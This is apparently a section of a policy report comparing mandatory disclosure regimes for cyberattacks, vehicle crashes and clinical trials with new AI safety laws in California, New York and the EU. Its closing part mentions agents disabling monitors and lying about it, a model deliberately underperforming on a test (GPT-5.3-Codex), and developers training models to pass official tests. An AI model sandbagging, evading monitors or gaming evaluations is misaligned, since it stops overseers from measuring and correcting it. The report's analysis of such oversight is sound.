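The SEC has had more success against misleading wording when it could compare a public statement with a company's internal records. In October 2024, four technology companies settled charges over how they had described intrusions connected to the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier. According to the SEC, Unisys described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical even though it knew hackers had stolen gigabytes of its data. Avaya said hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails, but it knew they had also reached at least 145 shared files. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings.

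These statements dated from before the 2023 rule, and the SEC relied on its older powers to act against companies that mislead investors. California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes a similar approach. But a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order also covers cars with advanced driver assistance, which requires a human driver to stay alert.

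NHTSA anticipated that a company might say its software wasn't driving at the moment of impact because it had handed control back to the driver a second earlier, so the order covers any qualifying crash in which the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Nobody has to decide whether the software was to blame, which makes this reporting trigger much harder to dispute than SB 53's test of whether a model used "deceptive techniques".

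Companies still have some control over which category their vehicles fall into. The order requires reports of most crashes of fully automated vehicles, but only more serious crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla sold a system called Full Self-Driving while telling California regulators that it was only driver assistance. That may have been technically correct, since a human had to supervise the car, but Tesla described the product quite differently to customers.

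NHTSA's crash report form has fields for details such as the date, place and injuries, plus a narrative in which the company describes what happened. A company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, which can hide evidence in the company's favour as well as against it. In 2025, Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes, while its competitor Waymo let the public read its narratives. Readers could count Tesla's crashes but couldn't tell from the reports whether a robotaxi had driven into a parked car or another driver had hit it.

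Counts alone can also mislead. In the first data NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these numbers, because it didn't know how far each company's cars had driven, and Tesla's cars automatically sent back more crash data than most. A company with good monitoring looked worse than one that didn't know about its crashes. AI developers with thorough monitoring would face the same problem if officials published raw incident counts.

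The most serious dispute was over how Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, reported a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, the part its software had most clearly caused.

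Video of the crash showed what the reports had omitted. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and later a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting it had filed a false report. The fines were small for a company of its size. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash, which did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Earlier that year, NHTSA had relaxed the reporting deadline for serious crashes from one day to five.

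### What the more effective rules had in common

Five features seem to matter: a fixed metric, a set format, an outside check, readers who can act on the information, and penalties large enough to influence a company. Five regimes are too few to show how much each one contributes, especially because several of the features usually occur together.

Clinical trials offer the most useful comparison because compliance with the same law varied so much. In Zou and colleagues' sample, where the FDA had already seen the data and companies needed its approval to sell their drugs, companies posted the results of every later trial. Across all the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, many of which had no such review, sponsors posted results for fewer than two-thirds. The samples differ in other ways, but the FDA's review and its power to block sales, together, probably explain much of the gap.

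The evidence for large fines is weaker. Mines became safer mainly because investors were paying attention, and reporting of trials improved even though the FDA collected no fines. DeVito and colleagues still think compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines, and the plateau they found supports that view. Cruise's experience suggests that losing permission to operate can matter more than a fine.

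A set format seems to limit spin only in the parts of a report that it covers. Trial reports had more spin in their conclusions than in their results, Tesla redacted narratives but not dates, and companies filled the open-ended section on cyberattacks with stock phrases. These findings fit the idea that spin collects where a rule leaves the wording open, but most of the studies didn't test whether the rule caused it to shift there.

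Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws on AI training data that also fit these older rules. The required disclosure may not serve the law's purpose, companies may not comply, and an accurate disclosure may not change what anyone does. The main problem is the first gap for the cyberattack rule and the second for the clinical trial rules. The mining rule narrowed the third gap by putting existing information where investors would use it.

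### How the AI rules compare

The scores below are judgements about the rules as written, because regulators have barely begun to enforce them.

| Feature | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric | None. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds | None yet. The state office could add reporting requirements by rule | Weak. Signatories must assess loss of control but design many of the tests |
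| Set format | Weak. The law lists topics, but a summary can be as vague as the developer likes | Weak to partial. Frameworks must go into detail, and the office could require more | Partial. The Model Report has prescribed contents, but the public summary can stay general |
| Outside check | Weak. Developers must describe the role of outside evaluators but needn't use any | Weak. The same, though the office could ask for more evidence by rule | Strong on paper. Signatories usually need outside evaluators, and officials can demand access to the model |
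| Readers able to act | Partial. Customers can read transparency reports, but few officials see the internal-use summaries | Partial. The same, but the office can share confidential filings with other agencies | Partial. Officials can restrict or recall a model, but the public sees little |
| Penalties that matter | Weak. At most $1 million per violation | Weak. At most $3 million for a repeat violation | Strong on paper. Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaches of the AI Act itself |

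The Code scores highest, mainly because officials can check what a signatory tells them, though the public benefits less. New York's score could rise without a new law, but most improvements in California would need one.

None of the three has a fixed metric. The clearest successes among the older rules relied on counting citations or pounds of a chemical, and that is the hardest feature to copy.

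### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Every factory can measure lead in pounds, but researchers have no agreed unit of misalignment. One developer might count each time an agent disables a monitor, while another counts only the cases where the agent also lies about doing so. Even with the same definition, their counts would depend on how difficult the tasks were and how hard the testers tried to provoke the behaviour.

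A metric might also become unreliable once developers' reputations depended on it, because a developer could train its model to pass the official test without improving its behavior in other situations. Unlike a chemical, a model can also react to being measured. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, sometimes did badly on a test deliberately.

The effects of AI laws are much harder to study because there are only a handful of developers to compare. Christensen and colleagues could compare mines that the rule covered with similar mines that it didn't, and DeVito and colleagues had more than 4,000 trials. Enforcing the AI laws should be easier, though, than the FDA's job, since the FDA must track thousands of trials.

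AI tests also change from year to year as models become too capable for them. If a developer replaces a test, a lower rate of bad behaviour might mean that the model improved or that the new test is easier. The toxic release figures were similarly hard to compare whenever the EPA changed its list of chemicals, so Graham and Miller followed only the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout. AI developers could similarly keep a few old tests alongside the new ones. Apollo's sabotage test already allows one such comparison, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

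Advance registration might be easier to adopt than a common metric. If developers had to record a test's purpose and main measure before running it, they couldn't later redefine it as a test designed to elicit deception, and outsiders could see which results were missing. But a drug trial takes months to plan, while an engineer may invent a misalignment test and run it the same day. Registration would suit large pre-release evaluations better than this exploratory work, which produces many of the most surprising findings.
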